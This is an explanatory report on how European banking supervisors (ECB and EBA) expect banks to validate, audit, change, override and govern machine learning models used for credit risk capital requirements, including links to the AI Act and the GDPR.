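A bank can repeat a single rating without training the model again. To show why a company received grade 5 in March, the bank needs the inputs and the model version it used then. In paragraph 53, the ECB calls it best practice to have an IT system that keeps model versions and tracks every step and choice, so that the bank can reproduce and verify the model's decisions. A bank would be wise to record its software versions too, since an update can change the result that a given seed produces.

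### What validators have to challenge

A bank's validators must examine every internal model before its first use or a material change, and then once a year. They test whether it ranks borrowers well, whether its probabilities of default (PDs) match later default rates and whether its ratings are stable. For machine learning models, the ECB adds in paragraph 43 that validators should judge whether the complexity is justified and how far the results depend on the modelling approach, the hyperparameters and the randomness of training. They should pay particular attention to overfitting and to performance on data from outside the training sample and from other periods.

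Storing the random seed makes a result repeatable but does not make it reliable. Validators could train the mortgage model 20 times with different seeds and compare the grades. If a €200,000 loan falls into the safer grade in 12 runs and the riskier one in 8, the bank must hold about €4,000 or €8,000 of capital against it, depending on an arbitrary choice of seed. A few loans near the boundary will unavoidably change grade, but if a large part of the portfolio does, the ranking is not robust.

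Developers often choose hyperparameters by judgement, and the EBA recommends that validators check the reasoning, which requires deep knowledge of the method. Where developers chose the hyperparameters by minimising prediction error, validators should check that this introduced no bias. The EBA also predicted that validators would find it harder to trace the cause when a complex model's performance falls. In response, the ECB expects them to use explainability techniques to find where the model works poorly and why.

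Some standard tests need adapting. To check the stability of a model's design, validators normally re-estimate the risk drivers' weights on a longer or more recent sample and compare them with the original weights. A random forest of several hundred trees has no short list of weights. Validators could instead compare the curves that show how the probability of default responds to each driver, but the ECB does not say which comparison it would accept.

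Banks must already fully validate material models at least every three years, including the design check and a comparison with outside data. For machine learning models, the ECB sets no specific frequency but says the appropriate one "might actually be higher", depending on the model's complexity and risk, so that the bank finds serious faults in reasonable time.

Machine learning also makes a model more likely to count as material, which gives validators more work. For a non-material model, they can take into account some annual tests by the credit risk control unit, which monitors the ratings and may also help to design the models. For a material model, they have to test its ranking power, its stability and the accuracy of its PDs without relying on those tests. Most respondents to the EBA said that validators need special skills, while a few saw no particular difficulty compared with validators'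 current work.

The quality of this work matters more under the faster procedure that the ECB introduced in October 2026, because an error that validators miss can now affect capital before the ECB inspects the model. The 98% floor on risk weights limits how far such an error can reduce capital requirements. If the old model in the mortgage example gave the correct average K of 2.99% and the new one gives 2.74%, the floor keeps the bank's average K at about 2.93%.

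### Ratings that follow the economic cycle

The EBA was also concerned that machine learning may make ratings more "point-in-time". Such ratings reflect a borrower's current condition, so they worsen in a recession and improve in a boom. "Through-the-cycle" ratings depend more on lasting characteristics and change less. A model that reacts quickly to recent account balances could move many borrowers from a grade with a 1% probability of default to one with 2% at the start of a recession. With an LGD of 20%, the capital required for their mortgages would rise by more than half, just as the bank's losses were increasing.

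Point-in-time ratings are not necessarily less accurate, and may be better at identifying borrowers who are about to default. But they can make capital requirements swing quickly, and validators may struggle to tell whether a gap between predicted and actual defaults comes from the economic cycle or a fault in the model. The EBA recommends analysing how stable borrowers' grades are, in light of the bank's approach to ratings, and how the links between drivers and the model's output change between releases.

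Section 9 has no matching passage on the economic cycle. The ECB's general rules for credit risk models cover part of the problem. They require validators to check every year how stable ratings are, for example by counting how many borrowers change grade, and to set thresholds that trigger further investigation. A model trained on a few calm years could pass these checks until the next recession, which is another reason to test it on data from a different period.

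### The independence of validators

Validators would struggle to challenge a model freely if they built it or depend on those who did. For credit and market risk, the ECB recognises three ways to separate validators from developers. The most robust is to place them in separate units that report to different senior managers. A less robust option is to have two units under the same senior manager. The least robust is to have separate staff within a single unit, which the ECB thinks could suit small entities not classed as systemically important.

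These arrangements apply to all models, but paragraph 42 adds that extensive use of machine learning may call for a more robust arrangement. This probably changes little for the largest banks, which should already have the most robust arrangement because of their size and complexity. A medium-sized bank with both units under its head of risk might have to place the validators under a different senior manager if it moved most of its PD models to gradient boosting. The ECB does not define "extensive", but a single module that processes annual reports would probably not qualify.

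### When internal audit looks more closely

Internal auditors check the work of both developers and validators and report directly to the bank's management body. The CRR requires them to review the rating systems at least once a year. The ECB allows auditors to meet this requirement by assessing the risks in all areas each year, then carrying out a thorough review, or deep dive, where the risk is higher. The remaining areas get a deep dive at least once every three years.

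For machine learning, auditors should consider whether the technique itself raises the risk. If a model is highly complex, or changes by itself in response to new data, the ECB expects the bank to typically treat the risk as increased and include a deep dive in the annual audit plan. Read literally, this means a deep dive every year, instead of every three years, for as long as the model stays highly complex. Because the ECB says "typically", a bank could argue that a stable model with a clean record needs fewer. The ECB also recommends extra audits outside the plan if new shortcomings or unexpected events come to light.

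Auditors must also consider whether their usual techniques still produce meaningful results. With a regression, an auditor can recalculate the scores of a sample of borrowers by hand. This is impractical with a model made up of several hundred decision trees, so the auditor would have to run the stored version of the model on the original inputs and compare the results with the grades the bank assigned.

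## Model changes, human judgement and use in lending decisions

Validators and auditors cannot challenge a model they do not understand, and neither can the credit officers and managers who rely on its results. In paragraph 36 of the guide, the ECB expects developers, validators, internal auditors, model users, senior managers, the management body and the risk committee to know as much about machine learning as their duties require. For all internal models, the bank also has to document the skills each group needs, train people to that level and review the training regularly.

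In 2021, the EBA recommended that the board and senior managers receive high-level documentation naming at least the drivers that matter most in assigning grades. Banks told the EBA that they could deepen their expertise by hiring specialists, training staff and moving people between departments. One association considered expertise the greatest challenge in developing machine learning models for the IRB approach.

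Paragraph 37 extends the expectation to each relevant legal entity in a banking group. If developers in Paris build a model that an Italian subsidiary uses to calculate its own capital requirement, some people at the subsidiary have to understand the technique too.

A bank remains responsible for a model that an outside firm builds. Paragraph 55 asks banks to cover machine learning models explicitly in their outsourcing policies. Most of the detailed requirements are in the ECB's general rules on outsourcing, which also apply to work delegated within a group. The contract should give supervisors full and timely access to the information they need, including how the firm developed the model. The bank needs enough information to validate the model on its own borrowers, and a plan in case the firm stops maintaining it. People who developed models for the bank should not validate models there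 until a cooling-off period has passed.

A vendor that treats its algorithm as a trade secret would find it hard to accept these terms. One respondent told the EBA that worries about intellectual property make it harder to work with outsiders. Banks generally were not outsourcing the development of machine learning models and did not plan to.

### Which changes need approval

Delegated Regulation 529/2014 divides changes to IRB models into three categories. A bank needs permission for a material change. It must notify the supervisor of some lesser changes at least two months in advance, which gives the supervisor time to reclassify them as material. It can report the rest after making them. Retraining an approved model counts as a change, unlike entering a borrower's new income in it.

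The ECB expects each bank's policy to define what counts as a change to a machine learning model. The bank has to decide, for example, how to treat a new random seed or a software update that slightly alters the results. For market risk, the policy should also separate changes from routine maintenance, such as correcting errors.

A first switch from a largely traditional model to a mostly machine learning one should generally count as material (paragraph 39). The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would make this more precise by distinguishing three types of model: simple linear models such as regressions, simple non-linear models, and more complex models such as random forests or neural networks. Any switch between types would need approval regardless of its effect on capital, even a switch from a random forest back to a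 regression. A switch within a type, such as from a random forest to a neural network, would need approval only if it met another criterion.

The draft, which the EBA published in March 2026, takes effect only after the European Commission adopts it. Its main purpose is to reduce the number of material changes. Banks had complained that approval sometimes took several years, and the EBA agreed that supervisors received too many applications under the existing rules. The EBA considered relying only on the size of the fall in risk-weighted exposures, which would have removed about 70% of material changes. It rejected this because a fundamental change in how a model ranks borrowers may affect capital only at another stage of the economic cycle.

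Under the draft, a change is material if it cuts the risk-weighted exposures covered by a rating system by 15% or more, or the bank's total for credit risk by 1.5% or more. For a banking group, the total is consolidated. A cut of at least 5% within the rating system requires advance notice. The EBA decided against lowering the thresholds for material changes because most of the additional changes classed as material would not have warranted a review.

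Only reductions count towards these thresholds. An update could move a third of borrowers to a different grade and leave total capital unchanged. The ECB therefore reminds banks in paragraph 40 that a significant change in the ranking of borrowers, or in their distribution across grades, is also material. The draft raises this test from a "significant" change to a "fundamental" one and lets the bank define how to measure it, which leaves banks considerable discretion over updates that the numerical thresholds miss.

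### Models that update themselves

The ECB allows dynamic models, which change by themselves in response to new inputs. In paragraph 41, it expects a bank to justify using one, monitor its performance, and analyse how each update affects its results and logic. The bank must also prevent material changes, and changes that require advance notice, from taking effect automatically.

A model's logic can change even when its performance does not decline. Suppose a government lets households postpone loan repayments for a year. Missed payments almost disappear from the data, so a dynamic model shifts weight from payment records to account balances. It may still rank borrowers well that year, but underestimate the risk of those who miss payments once the scheme ends.

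Monitoring should also detect drift, meaning changes in the model's performance. The ECB gives little guidance on this. A footnote refers to paragraph 63 for the ECB's expectations on drift, but that paragraph deals with explainability techniques.

Small updates can also add up. Suppose a rating system has risk-weighted exposures of €1,000 million under the last model version the supervisor approved. The bank then retrains the model every quarter during an economic boom, and each update cuts those exposures by 4%.

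| Update | Risk-weighted exposures | Cut from previous version | Cut from approved version | Category under the draft, by total cut alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €960.0 million | 4% | 4.0% | Report afterwards |
| Second | €921.6 million | 4% | 7.8% | Two months' notice |
| Third | €884.7 million | 4% | 11.5% | Two months' notice |
| Fourth | €849.3 million | 4% | 15.1% | Approval |

If the bank compared each version only with the one before, it would never reach even the 5% threshold. The regulation prevents this by forbidding banks to split a material change into several smaller ones. The draft adds that modifications of the same nature count as one change, unless the change takes more than a year to introduce and the bank notifies the supervisor of a phased plan. A bank could hardly write such a plan for updates that the model has not yet produced.

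The bank also has to make the comparison on the same loans at the same date. Otherwise, the figures would mix the effect of the updates with that of new lending and repayments. In practice, the bank must be able to run the approved version on today's portfolio long after it has stopped using that version.

The 1.5% threshold can apply much sooner. If this rating system makes up half of the bank's total for credit risk, the first update alone reduces that total by 2%, so it needs approval.

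Even the first update in the table would probably require advance notice for another reason. The draft requires such notice when a bank changes the weights of its risk drivers, or re-estimates a model on new data beyond the yearly addition of the latest observations. Retraining a model every quarter does both, so the bank would have to hold back each update for two months. Although the ECB allows dynamic models in principle, a credit risk model used to calculate capital can in practice do little more than generate proposed updates.

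Banks have a further reason to stay below the thresholds for approval because the 98% floor in the ECB's faster approval procedure does not apply to changes that need only notice. If a bank replaces a regression with a random forest and cuts its risk-weighted exposures by 3%, it can use only a 2% cut until the ECB lifts the floor. A bank that cuts its risk-weighted exposures by 14% by adjusting its regression could use the full reduction after two months, provided the change met no other criterion for materiality and the supervisor did not object.

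### What the EBA advised on updates

In 2021, the EBA advised banks to update their models infrequently, because credit risk, unlike market risk, is not supposed to change often. A break in economic conditions, in the bank's processes or in the data might justify an update. The EBA also told banks always to compare a changed model with the last approved one, so that many insignificant changes could not add up to a material change unnoticed.

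The EBA's 2023 version kept the advice on frequency but replaced the sentence about the last approved model with references to two legal rules, on changes in ranking and on splitting, which the ECB later cited too. The result should be the same, but the 2021 wording was clearer about what banks should measure. The ECB comes close to restoring that wording in paragraph 41, where it expects monitoring to show when a series of automatic changes has become material.

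The 2023 report also clarified that banks may let a challenger model retrain itself as often as they like. The rules on model changes apply only when a bank updates the rating system it uses for capital. A bank can therefore run a self-training challenger beside a fixed model and apply for a change once the challenger has performed better for long enough. The rating system then adapts more slowly than if it retrained itself, but it can still incorporate new data.

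Banks raised the subject again in the EBA's consultation on its draft rules, which closed in March 2025. Some respondents wanted lighter treatment for recalibrations that only add another year of data. They argued that the existing approach might deter banks from developing machine learning models. The EBA made no change. It replied that the CRR requires banks to notify supervisors of all changes, and repeated that credit risk models should rarely need updating.

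The banks' complaint is weaker than it first appears, because a bank can report a routine annual recalibration after making it, unless the change meets another criterion. The complaint is stronger for models that learn from rapidly changing data, such as account balances, where a year's delay could make the model somewhat less accurate. Even for these models, the CRR requires a PD based on a long-run average, so capital requirements should not follow every change in the data.

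### When people correct the model

A credit officer sometimes has information that the model lacks. If a company's record shows a late payment that was the bank's own error, the officer can make an input override by correcting the record and running the model again. If the company has just lost a customer who provided 40% of its sales, and the model uses last year's accounts, the officer can make an output override by moving the company from grade 4 to grade 6.

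An officer can only make a sound correction if they know which information the model already uses. For example, if a model with 200 drivers already includes falling account balances, an officer who downgrades a company for the same reason counts the problem twice. The ECB therefore expects staff to consult explainability techniques before an override, and advises banks to record which techniques they used each time. For models with very many drivers, the bank should also document what information the model lacked and why it was relevant. Anyone changing an input should have comprehensive information on all the others. Overrides of inputs and of the model's output should both remain exceptional.

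Banks should also measure, if possible, how much human judgement adds to the model's performance (paragraph 75). They can calculate the AUC, the measure of ranking quality, with and without the overrides. They can also compare actual defaults with the number expected under each PD. Suppose officers move 100 companies from a grade with a PD of 1% to one with 3%, and three default within a year. The expected number was one under the model's PD and three under the officers', so the officers seem to have been right. But if the model's PD was correct, three or more defaults would still occur about 8% of the time. Since overrides should be rare, a bank may need several years of them to reach a firm conclusion.

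In paragraph 74, the ECB expects banks to treat excessive overrides, or an accumulation of poor justifications, as a strong sign of a problem with the model's design, particularly its complexity. This makes sense when officers keep correcting the same kind of error. If they downgrade most construction companies, for example, the model probably lacks a driver that matters in construction. But officers may also override the model often because they are reacting to a sudden crisis or upgrading clients to win their business.

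Overrides are a much less useful signal when they are rare. Officers may leave the ratings alone because the model is good, or because they assume that a model with 200 drivers must already account for what they know. The second reason becomes more likely as models become more complex, so the most excessively complex models might produce very few overrides. The ECB's expectations could also discourage overrides, because each one requires an explanation and a detailed record, which a busy officer can avoid by accepting the model's grade.

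A bank could check for this kind of deference by giving officers test files that contain deliberate errors, such as sales figures with an extra zero, and counting how many they notice. It could also review the files of companies that defaulted for clear warnings that the model could not use and nobody acted on. The ECB does not ask for either test in section 9, although it expects explanations to support informed human judgement.

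### The use test

Under Article 144 of the CRR, the ratings and loss estimates that a bank uses to calculate its capital requirements must also play an essential role in its risk management, credit approval and other decisions. The EBA explained in 2021 that this requirement, known as the use test, prevents banks from building models merely to lower their capital requirements. A bank that also lends on the basis of a model loses money if the model is wrong, so it has a reason to make the model accurate.

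The ECB expects banks to define a machine learning model's purpose, function and limits in their policies. If a bank uses the model to calculate capital requirements but leaves all or part of it out of lending or risk management, the bank has to document adequate reasons (paragraph 70).

The ECB does not list acceptable reasons for leaving a model out of lending decisions. A model that relies on a year of repayment records cannot rate a new applicant who has none, which seems an adequate reason to use a separate model for applications. A bank would find it harder to justify leaving a model out because credit officers distrust it, since the bank would still be relying on that model to calculate its capital requirement.

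A bank may also adapt its capital model for use in lending decisions, for example by updating it more often or adding drivers. The ECB warns that this can introduce bias, particularly if the new drivers contain discriminatory information or come from sources such as social media.

The bank may also use the model in stress tests to assess how much capital it would need in a severe recession. The results must be explainable, plausible and not overly optimistic (paragraph 72). If unemployment never exceeded 10% in a decision tree's training data, the tree makes the same prediction for 15% as for 10%, because all its unemployment thresholds are below 10%. A random forest built from such trees would understate losses in the severe recession being tested.

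### The AI Act and data protection

The use test also connects capital models to the EU's AI Act, which imposes extra duties on providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, because a wrong or discriminatory result can deny someone a loan or a home. Models that rate companies are not in this category.

In 2023, the EBA argued that the draft Act's high-risk category should cover only systems used to grant loans, and not IRB models as such. The final Act, adopted in 2024, largely reflects this view. It classes systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or credit scores as high-risk, except those for detecting financial fraud. Under one of its recitals, systems used to calculate banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk.

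However, a bank that uses the same model for capital and for consumer lending cannot rely on that recital for the lending. The EBA predicted that the Act would affect IRB models indirectly in this way, as the ECB also describes in footnote 5 of the guide.

The EBA compared the draft Act with banking law and found that most of the Act's requirements overlapped with existing rules or were consistent with them. Others were administrative, such as keeping technical documentation for ten years, and would not affect how a model works. The difficult requirements were testing for bias and ensuring human oversight, which could change the model.

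Suppose a bank uses one random forest both to approve consumer loans and to calculate capital, and a test shows that borrowers' postcodes act as a proxy for ethnic origin. If the bank stops using postcodes for lending but keeps them for capital, it has to justify the difference under the use test. If it removes them from both, the ranking of borrowers may change enough to need the ECB's approval.

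The EBA hoped to limit such conflicts, arguing that a well-functioning and well-governed model that separates borrowers by credit risk does not in itself breach fundamental rights. This is only partly convincing, because a model can predict defaults accurately and still rely on a variable that stands in for ethnic origin. The EBA acknowledged that the capital rules are not designed to prevent unlawful discrimination. More practically, it advised investigating any non-financial driver that predicts default and looking for a financial one that predicts it equally well.

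Data protection law raises a similar problem, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of sensitive personal data, such as health, religion or trade union membership. The EBA noted that the draft consumer credit directive barred lenders from using such data to assess creditworthiness. A bank can easily leave a "religion" column out of a regression, but finding every sensitive detail in the text of customers' payments is much harder, since a transfer might mention a hospital, a church or union dues. The ECB does not enforce the GDPR, but says in the guide that it may consider the risks a bank faces from breaking such laws.
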